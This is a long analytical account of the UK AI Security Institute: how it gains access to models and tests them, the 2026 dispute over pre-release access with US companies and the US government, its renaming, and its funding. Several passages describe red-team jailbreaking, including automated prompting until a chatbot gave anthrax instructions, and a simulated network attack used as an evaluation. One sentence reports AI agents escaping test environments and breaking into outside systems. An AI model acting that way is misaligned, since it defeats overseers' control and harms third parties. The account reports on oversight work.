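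MPs took this up the next month. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, which announced its last report before the election, the Commons technology committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. The chair, Greg Clark, described Bletchley as an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, and his committee treated a refusal as a breach of it. That overstated the companies' promise. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* more accurately described the arrangement as voluntary. Naming a company might have embarrassed it, but its refusal would not have broken any clause of the agreement.

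Access improved later that year, partly because the American institute had made a firmer arrangement with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release, and the British and American institutes then began testing together. Google DeepMind, in London, remained the only leading developer based in Britain.

### One evaluation, from access to release

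The institute cannot test every model, so it chooses them by how dangerous they might be, using rough guides such as the computing power used to train them and how many people will be able to use them. It then has to persuade the developer to give it access early enough for the findings to matter. Release dates move, and a company racing a competitor may release a model only a few weeks after finishing it, so the testers have to work within whatever time they get.

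The developer rarely hands over the model itself. Its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, are its most valuable property, and they normally stay on its own computers while testers send questions and tasks over a connection. A model that refuses to discuss toxins may have no knowledge of them, or it may have a great deal and have been trained to decline, and testers cannot tell which from the refusal alone. They therefore want a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply, to measure what the model can do. They also want the version intended for customers, to find out whether the safeguards hold.

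The institute uses several testing methods. The simplest is a long list of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. To test practical skills, the institute gives the model tools to act on its own and sets it tasks in a simulated environment, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Specialists known as a red team act as attackers and try to break the model's safeguards. The institute also runs studies in which ordinary people attempt a laboratory task with and without a model's help, because a model that passes a biology exam may still be no help to a beginner in a laboratory.

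*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, describes a red team at work in May 2026. Four testers in an office on Parliament Square tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an automated program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who led the team, said that the companies try to fix what it finds and then report back.

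The developer therefore sees the results first, and usually in the most detail. The institute also works with the national security agencies, which have their own reasons to know how a new model could help a hostile state. The public sees less, because some findings would help an attacker and others are commercial secrets. The institute decides case by case what to publish and whether to name the model. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot whose safeguards failed on anthrax.

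If the results are bad, the institute can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release. It has said since its foundation that developers remain responsible for their own decisions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, found that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block one whose risks they thought unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

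Two developers have told Parliament how they would respond to a warning about a model from the institute or the intelligence services. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Lord Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic and was formerly Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, appeared before the Commons business committee in the autumn of 2026. According to TVN24's Polish report of the hearing, *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would investigate at once, and could pause training or deployment or decide not to release the model. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would take a model off the market if an agency produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

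Those answers are more definite than the ones either company gave at Bletchley, but both have limits. Anthropic would itself judge whether the evidence was convincing, and both men pointed out that other firms sometimes run the models on their own infrastructure, where the developer may not be able to switch them off. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still concluded in its report that November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

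### What the tests have found

In April 2024 the institute tested five publicly available large language models. It published the results on 20 May under colour names such as Red and Purple, without identifying the developers. The testers asked the models more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, which experts had written privately so that the answers would not be in the training data. Several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved simple hacking puzzles designed for school pupils but struggled with those for university students. Two could complete software tasks on their own that would take an engineer less than an hour, but none could plan and carry out a longer one.

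The models did worst in the tests of their safeguards. All five gave harmful answers when testers used basic methods to get round their restrictions, and some did so even without those methods. The finding was useful, but the institute had not needed anyone's permission to obtain it. Because the institute did not name the models, a hospital or bank choosing between the five could not tell which was the weakest. It may have withheld the names to keep the companies' goodwill while it was still asking most of them for earlier access.

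The test of OpenAI's o1 that December came much closer to the original plan. The British institute and its American counterpart ran separate tests on o1 before its release and published a joint report. They tested its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with models already on sale, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American tests produced the clearest figures. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model, and the gap came from three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved. On tasks that involved improving another AI system, o1 made 48% as much progress as the best human solutions, and the best comparison model made 49%.

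The two institutes found that o1 made one moderate advance and was otherwise much like its rivals. They warned that they had limited time and resources, and that more effort might have revealed more of the model's abilities. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but they cannot fully show that it lacks one, because a better tester might have found it. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their joint report on 18 December, 13 days after the public could buy the product.

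A year later the institute pooled two years of results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models managed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half of them in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that would require up to ten years of human experience. The length of some hacking tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In biology, models were helping untrained people succeed at laboratory work they could not otherwise have done.

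The same report contains the best evidence that testing changes products. The red team measures how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round a model's safety rules in general. Between two generations of model, that time rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold improvement. The institute had been passing its findings to the developers throughout, so it probably deserves some of the credit, but the companies have strong reasons to improve their safeguards anyway and nobody can separate the two effects. The institute could still bypass every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

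The institute's most consequential test came in April 2026, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

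The main exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole sequence, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, three successes in ten would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but gives little indication of how often. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute said it could not tell how the model would fare against a well-protected target.

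Within days of the result, ministers cited the institute's test in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, as evidence that attacks which once needed rare expertise were becoming easier. They told company leaders to prepare. Without the test, ministers would have had only Anthropic's description of its own product. The institute had struggled to get early access in 2024, but that access now gave the British government information that its counterparts in Europe lacked.

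### Whether voluntary tests can give assurance

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued in 2024 that testing on these terms cannot assure anybody that a model is safe, partly because of weaknesses in testing itself. Its researchers interviewed 16 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and reported that the evaluations of the time were useful but easy to game. Test questions leak into training data, so a model may have already seen them, and a developer can select the results that make its model look good. A model can also behave well in a laboratory but badly in a benefits office or a school, where the users and the consequences of a mistake are different.

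The Ada Lovelace researchers also argued that an evaluator who depends on a company's permission gets only the access the company chooses, for as long as it chooses, and has no remedy if the company ignores the findings. They contrasted this with medicines, which a manufacturer can't sell until it has satisfied a regulator. They wanted the institute to have legal powers to demand models and the information behind them, and regulators to have the power to stop a release.

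The AI Safety Institute had already conceded much of this in describing its methods. It called its work a second check on the developers' own tests, said that it would not declare any system safe, and described the science of evaluation as immature. On that view, the critics were asking for assurance that the institute had never offered. When the Trends Report came out, Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, instead described the institute's purpose as working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people used the models.

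This is a fair defence of the institute but not of the system around it, because nobody else in that system provided the assurance either. Ministers often spoke as if the testing did more than the testers claimed. The critics' argument about context is also weaker for the dangers the institute was mainly built to study. Whether a chatbot discriminates against benefit claimants depends heavily on how an office uses it, but the ability to take over a computer network is largely a property of the model and its tools, so a laboratory can measure much of it.

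The critics were right that the institute depends on companies' permission to test their models. The evidence is mixed on a lesser concern, that this dependence will make the institute go easy on them. In 2024 it published test results without naming the models, which fits that concern. But in 2026, after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems, the institute published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. A few weeks later Anthropic released the next version without British testing.

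### How access broke down in 2026

The first sign of trouble came in June, just after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, both of which the institute had tested. A minister told peers on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had the models before release (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then they were no longer available. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in America, according to a protest by American senators (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The department cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. The concern turned out to be a narrow method of getting round the safeguards.

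Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. After private talks, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode lasted 18 days. It showed that an American official could cut off British users, including the institute, with almost no warning. The Cabinet Office seems to have reached the same conclusion, since by August it had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

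Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, presenting it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity. Because some safeguards were relaxed, Anthropic offered the model only to approved organisations, all of them American at first. The institute was not among them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Officials told the Financial Times, which broke the story, that they feared the start of a trend. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release just a week earlier.

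Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, and he pointed to Narayan's new seat in the Cabinet.

MPs were already impatient with the institute for another reason. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a date, which fell during the party conference recess. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The letter did not mention Mythos 5.1, but de Zoete discussed it in his reply, which is the closest thing to an official British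 account of what happened. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute spoke with Anthropic daily and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official defended the request by saying that the companies were American, and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that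 comes out".

British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, but they were working to get it back. Narayan raised the issue with American officials and company executives at a meeting hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and again at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

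### The company's choice or the American government's

Two reports disagree about why Mythos 5.1 was not submitted for UK safety review, and neither account is fully supported. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, implying that the decision was the company's. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed it to a request from Washington.

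De Zoete wrote in his letter that Anthropic had told the institute about the decision, and he described a rule that shut out every foreign organisation. He gave no reason for the rule and did not mention the American government. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had offered the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Financial Times reported that some Whitehall officials suspected the company had acted at the American administration's request, but this was unconfirmed at the time, according to a Russian-language summary of the story, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment on the British complaint, but it had said at the launch that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

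That last statement is the best evidence of American involvement, since a company does not need to coordinate with a government over a decision that is wholly its own. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" also suggests it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to the British testers in the same few weeks, which seems to count against it. But the request Politico described was for American testing to come first, and Astra may already have been through that testing, though this is a guess. It is also possible that Anthropic, which had seen the Commerce Department shut down its two best models in June, decided on its own not to risk sending the next one abroad.

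The case of the models of 22 September is clearer. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official who defended the policy, and later British statements are consistent with its report. Narayan thanked both the companies and the American government for the conversations that led to access, which suggests that Washington had been restricting it. The restriction was a request, unlike the legal order in June. The formal American system for reviewing models before release, which President Donald Trump set up under Executive Order 14409, was also voluntary, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

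In September both governments were relying on the companies' consent, and the companies gave way to the American one. They had good reason to, since the Commerce Department had already shown that it could turn a request into an order overnight. The British government could make no comparable threat. The documents suggest that Anthropic decided in consultation with Washington to withhold Mythos 5.1, though the extent of the pressure is unknown. They also suggest that the American government was the main cause of the wider interruption three weeks later.

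The institute could do very little about either. It could test Opus 5.5 and the new OpenAI models once they were on sale, like any other customer, but a warning would then have come too late to affect the release. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale, so the institute could not test it that way. The institute's American counterpart had access, but it is much smaller, with about $10 million for 2026 according to the New York Times, and it was part of the government that had asked for the restriction. Ministers therefore had to negotiate.

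The legal power to demand models that Labour's promised bill might have created would have helped more against a company than against Washington. MPs on the business committee acknowledged that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a company under an American order not to share its model could then obey both governments only by keeping the model out of the British market, which would protect the public from that model but leave the institute knowing nothing about it. A British legal duty would have been more useful if the obstacle was a company's reluctance or an informal American request, because it would have given the company a reason to refuse Washington, or at least some bargaining power.

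Pressed on how long the October settlement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was confident about the latest models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that the government did not list the others under test. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Google, to hold back, so the announcement did not by itself establish that those two companies had resumed giving access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as having worked "to retain access", which avoids admitting that any had been lost.

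Later statements suggest that the old arrangement returned unchanged. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but judged that its way of working had been under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. At the end of November Burnham was still urging developers to be open about their models, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). On 30 November a Conservative MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. The minister Chris Elmore replied in writing on 3 December that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and that it "continues to test the world's most capable models prior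 to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

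## What the institute's staff have changed inside government

The institute cannot give orders to ministers or companies, so its staff can change policy only by persuading people who hold power. They do this by advising ministers in private, producing findings that ministers act on, working with other governments, and sharing the tools they build. Public documents contain at least one example of each, but private advice, which may matter most, is the least documented.

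### An adviser in Downing Street

In August 2025 Keir Starmer's government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, the prime minister's adviser on AI. She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025), she reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary and split her time between that role and her existing job at the institute. The institute's findings no longer had to go through a department to reach the prime minister, because one of the people responsible for them now advised him directly.

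Henry de Zoete, the institute's director in 2026, moved in the other direction, having earlier been the prime minister's AI adviser. Clifford had been vice chair of the institute's advisory board. All three advisers have therefore held a post at the institute or on its board.

This is strong evidence of access, but it does not show what Leung did with it. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for an AI deal with Ukraine, for setting up AI Growth Zones across Britain, and for building the institute. Neither he nor Burnham named a decision about frontier developers that she had changed, and ministers introduced no frontier AI bill during her 13 months as adviser. Outsiders can't tell whether she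 argued for one and lost, advised against it, or spent her time on other things, because advice to a prime minister is confidential.

Leung's double role also had a drawback, because she could not give Starmer a detached opinion of the institute's methods or budget. In December 2025, while employed to advise the prime minister on AI, she praised her own organisation's Frontier AI Trends Report as "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* gave both her titles beside the quotation.

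In October 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Burnham had set up in July to spread AI through public services and the economy. (It is unrelated to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.) She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

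### A test result and a letter to business

The best-documented case of a finding leading to action is the open letter that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent to business leaders on 15 April 2026, a few days after the institute published its test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) repeated the institute's claims that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had assessed before, and that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before.

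The ministers asked every company to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk at board level, regularly;
- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software and backups;
- follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and join its free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

The link between the test and the letter is unusually clear, since the ministers named the institute and gave its findings as their reason for writing. Jarvis's signature also shows that the findings had reached ministers outside the institute's department. Kendall and Jarvis might well have written something without the institute, though, because Anthropic's announcement was already public and they also mentioned OpenAI's expansion of its programme for cybersecurity users.

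Their requests were much less striking than the reason they gave. They acknowledged that the steps were the same ones the government recommended against traditional attacks, and the letter placed no legal duty on anyone. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects critical services, was already going through Parliament. On 20 May an MP asked whether ministers would change it to deal with the weaknesses that models like Mythos could exploit. The minister paid tribute to the institute and told the Commons that the government would keep the matter under review. By then, the institute's finding had led ministers to speak more urgently in public but not to change the law.

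### The international report and the institutes abroad

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to commission a joint summary of the science of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, who was already on the institute's advisory board, to chair the writing group, and based the secretariat at the institute. A panel of representatives from the participating countries advises the authors. The government specified at the start that the authors would summarise existing research and not recommend policies.

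The institute's staff therefore helped to produce the report without controlling its conclusions. Even so, a summary written for many governments can determine which risks officials feel able to take seriously. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained in February 2025 why the institute would keep studying loss of control, he cited the report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A minister had used a document the institute supported to defend part of the institute's programme. This influence is documented but fairly mild, because Bengio and other outside academics wrote the report and the risk was already in the institute's remit.

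Other countries, most clearly Australia, have also copied the institute, or at least the idea of it. Leung went there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the next year. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* reports that Narayan signed an agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026 under which the two institutes would share information about models, carry out research and possibly exchange staff. Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, told the New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. Shen had helped to organise Leung's visit, so she was not disinterested, but she did not work for the British government.

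Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. Britain's shares its methods with research bodies in the major economies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026 the network published an account of where its members agreed and disagreed about testing, according to the AI Security Institute. Research Professional News reported in May 2024 that the Commons technology committee had praised the institute for "shaping" the global discussion of AI safety.

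The institute had less influence in the United States, where Britain most needed it. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that the New York Times described as having some similarities to the British approach. That doesn't prove that American officials borrowed from it, and within four months the administration was asking companies to withhold new models from British testers.

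### Inspect and the research grants

Inspect is the institute's software for running evaluations. A tester writes the tasks, and the program gives them to a model, records what it does and scores the results. The institute publishes the code so that researchers elsewhere can use it and add to it. Laboratories that use Inspect can repeat and compare each other's tests much more easily than if each had written its own program. In a field without agreed standards, a popular tool can also become the standard by default.

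It is unclear whether Inspect has reached that position. The AI Security Institute describes it as something for the wider research community to build on, but doesn't say how many users it has or name any. It is easy to verify that Inspect was published, but any claim that it has changed how companies or other governments test models relies for now on the institute's own account.

The institute's grants are firmer evidence of its influence on research. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, a field that once depended heavily on effective altruist donors. Outside partners helped bring the fund's total to £27 million.

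### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announcing the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later he explained it to MPs in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee. No Act had defined the institute's remit, so Parliament had no vote on changing it.

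In the letter, Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department would deal with those through its work on checking AI products and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the £400,000 competition that peers had noted a year earlier. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open ones, whose weights anybody can download.

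| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | An early priority | Kept, with closer ties to defence and intelligence bodies |
| Loss of control | An early priority | Kept |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of the work on societal impacts | Kept; listed in 2026 as "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the work on societal impacts | Removed |
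| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not singled out | New team with the Home Office |
| Open models | Within scope | A leading role in testing them |

In the written statement, Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start. He called the new team and the closer partnership with the national security agencies the next stage of that work, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

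The record contradicts them on bias. The founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things the institute would test for, and suggested building tools to find bias in training data. Sunak promised that it would examine every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The institute also invited grant applications on whether AI might reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. But Hogarth was closer to the truth about where the institute had put its effort, since none of the tests it published in May 2024 measured bias.

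Critics objected to the institute dropping its focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias out, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI altogether. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the American research group AI Now Institute, focused on the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security-service use of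 frontier models, where the models' vulnerabilities could endanger national security.

Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. The timing fits, since Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit that same week. Vice President JD Vance announced at the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In Munich Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously and promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The institute also depended on those companies, and on its American counterpart, for access to models, so ministers had good reason to avoid the word "safety", which irritated the new administration. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle's stated reason for the new name was that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

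Meyer also thought that the institute no longer appeared to be working on AI running out of control. The speech, given the day after he published his article, proved him wrong on this point. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described losing control of advanced AI as a catastrophe to avoid "at all costs". By November 2026 the institute's list of research areas included alignment, control and autonomy, all of which bear on that danger. In July 2025 a junior minister described the institute as a body that gives governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*), which would have suited its old name just as well.

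The AI safety community lost the word "safety" from the institute's name but kept most of what it cared about. Researchers on bias and discrimination lost more. The public documents do not show whether anyone at the institute asked for the change or argued against it.

### Money and staff

| Date | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | £100 million for two years from April 2023 | 1 researcher |
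| February 2024 | £35.5 million for 2023–24 | 23 researchers |
| May 2024 | not given | Over 30 technical researchers |
| June 2025 | £240 million over the Spending Review period | not given |
| May 2026 | £360 million in government backing, covering several years | About 100 employees |
| November 2026 | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff |

The last two staff figures count different groups, so they do not show how fast the institute grew during 2026. The £66 million figure comes from the institute's website. In November the site still listed the institute as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham had abolished that department, so the figure may be out of date.

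The institute's funding has been steady. In 2023 the Conservatives promised to keep it at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the institute still needed it. That level was £64.5 million if the first two years' £100 million was divided as planned. Labour's £66 million is almost the same in cash but buys less because of inflation. In June 2025 the Treasury gave the institute £240 million in its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead. The Treasury also allotted up to £500 million to a new unit for building up British AI companies, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

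The institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million, nearly nine times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart gets. The Associated Press (2026) similarly put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. By then the Trump administration had renamed the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The New York Times compared the American figure with £360 million, but that British total covers several years. Ministers of both parties have clearly thought the institute worth paying for, which is good evidence that they value its work but much weaker evidence that they follow its advice.

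The institute still struggles to keep people, even though staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000. Some gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what they call a "tour of duty" in government. The institute has had at least three directors since 2023. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director in December 2025, having joined only a few months earlier, and de Zoete had replaced him by September 2026. Such turnover makes persuasion harder, because ministers are more likely to trust advisers they have known for some time.

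### What officials cannot do or show

Civil servants advise ministers in confidence, carry out what the ministers decide, and may not campaign. A researcher who joined the institute because she feared a catastrophe can tell a minister privately that Britain needs a law, but she cannot write a newspaper article demanding one, though her former colleagues outside government often do. DSIT likewise introduced the institute's Trends Report as evidence for decision makers that was "not intended to make policy recommendations", and the founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation.

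Ministers also decide the institute's purpose and its place in government. Kyle changed its remit in a speech. When Burnham moved it to the centre of government, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) mentioned the move in a single sentence of an announcement about growth and public services. A minister had said in an October 2024 written answer that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would have made such changes harder, but two years later it still had no statutory basis. Its staff may well have more influence closer to the prime minister, but a later prime minister could move them out again just as easily.

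Several claims about the institute's influence come only from the government. DSIT said in May 2026 that the institute's research "continues to inform UK policymaking" without giving an example. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan claimed that working with industry had improved the security of AI models. The institute says its access lets it support companies' safety decisions. These claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot check which policies or products would have been different without the institute.

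Secrecy can hide the institute's successes as well as its failures. Kyle said in Munich that results from testing foreign models would go to allies and not to the public. A warning that persuaded a minister to act quietly would leave no public record. One of the few pieces of advice to become public is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent in November 2026, which Downing Street published and Burnham quoted to a committee of MPs.

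## What Labour promised and what its bill would have required

Labour made its first detailed promise on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, when Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, said a Labour government would urgently introduce binding requirements for firms developing powerful AI. Companies would have to report before training models above a certain level of capability, and their safety tests would need independent oversight, as Lloyd (2023) reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* also listed tough information security among the requirements. Labour had dropped most of these details from its promises by the time it took office.

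### From test results to "appropriate legislation"

In February 2024 Kyle told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary arrangement with a "statutory code". Companies would have to share their safety test data with the government and the institute, according to UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024). He kept the requirements that companies give notice of very capable models and that tests have independent oversight, as the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Sharing test data is a smaller obligation than giving access to a model, because a developer could report its own hacking tests to the government without letting the institute run any.

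Kyle returned to the subject at London Tech Week on 12 June, three weeks before the election. Davies (2024), in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, quotes him as saying that Labour would "require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data" and put the institute on a statutory footing. He also reassured the companies that he did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, only to maintain its standards and make sure that new entrants had to meet them too. This was a sensible reason for a law, since a company that had never signed the Seoul commitments had not promised to meet those standards.

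In half a sentence of its manifesto that month, *Change* (2024), Labour promised to ensure the safe development and use of AI by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Both promises came under the heading "Driving innovation", just after a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office that would speed up approvals. The manifesto did not mention test data, advance notice or the institute.

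The King's Speech of 17 July was less firm. The new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" the developers of the most powerful models, according to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024). The official text names planned bills in brackets after the relevant passages. The sentence before the one on AI ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]", but no bill is named after the AI sentence.

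The most important change was the addition of "seek to", which turned a promise to legislate into a promise to try. The word "appropriate" left the content of the legislation entirely open. Replacing "binding regulation" with "requirements" mattered less, since a requirement in an Act is binding anyway, and both versions covered much the same companies. Ritchie and colleagues quote the sentence without "seek to", which makes the promise sound firmer, although they add that Labour had not fully committed to a bill.

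The press had expected an "AI Bill" in the King's Speech. The speech contained more than 35 bills, but on AI the government "stopped short of proposing any specific laws", according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). The government's background notes did not explain what the requirements would be. In teiss' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, the investor Nathan Benaich predicted that AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief". Deniston and colleagues suggested that ministers, who had been in office for less than two weeks, may not have had time to work out the details.

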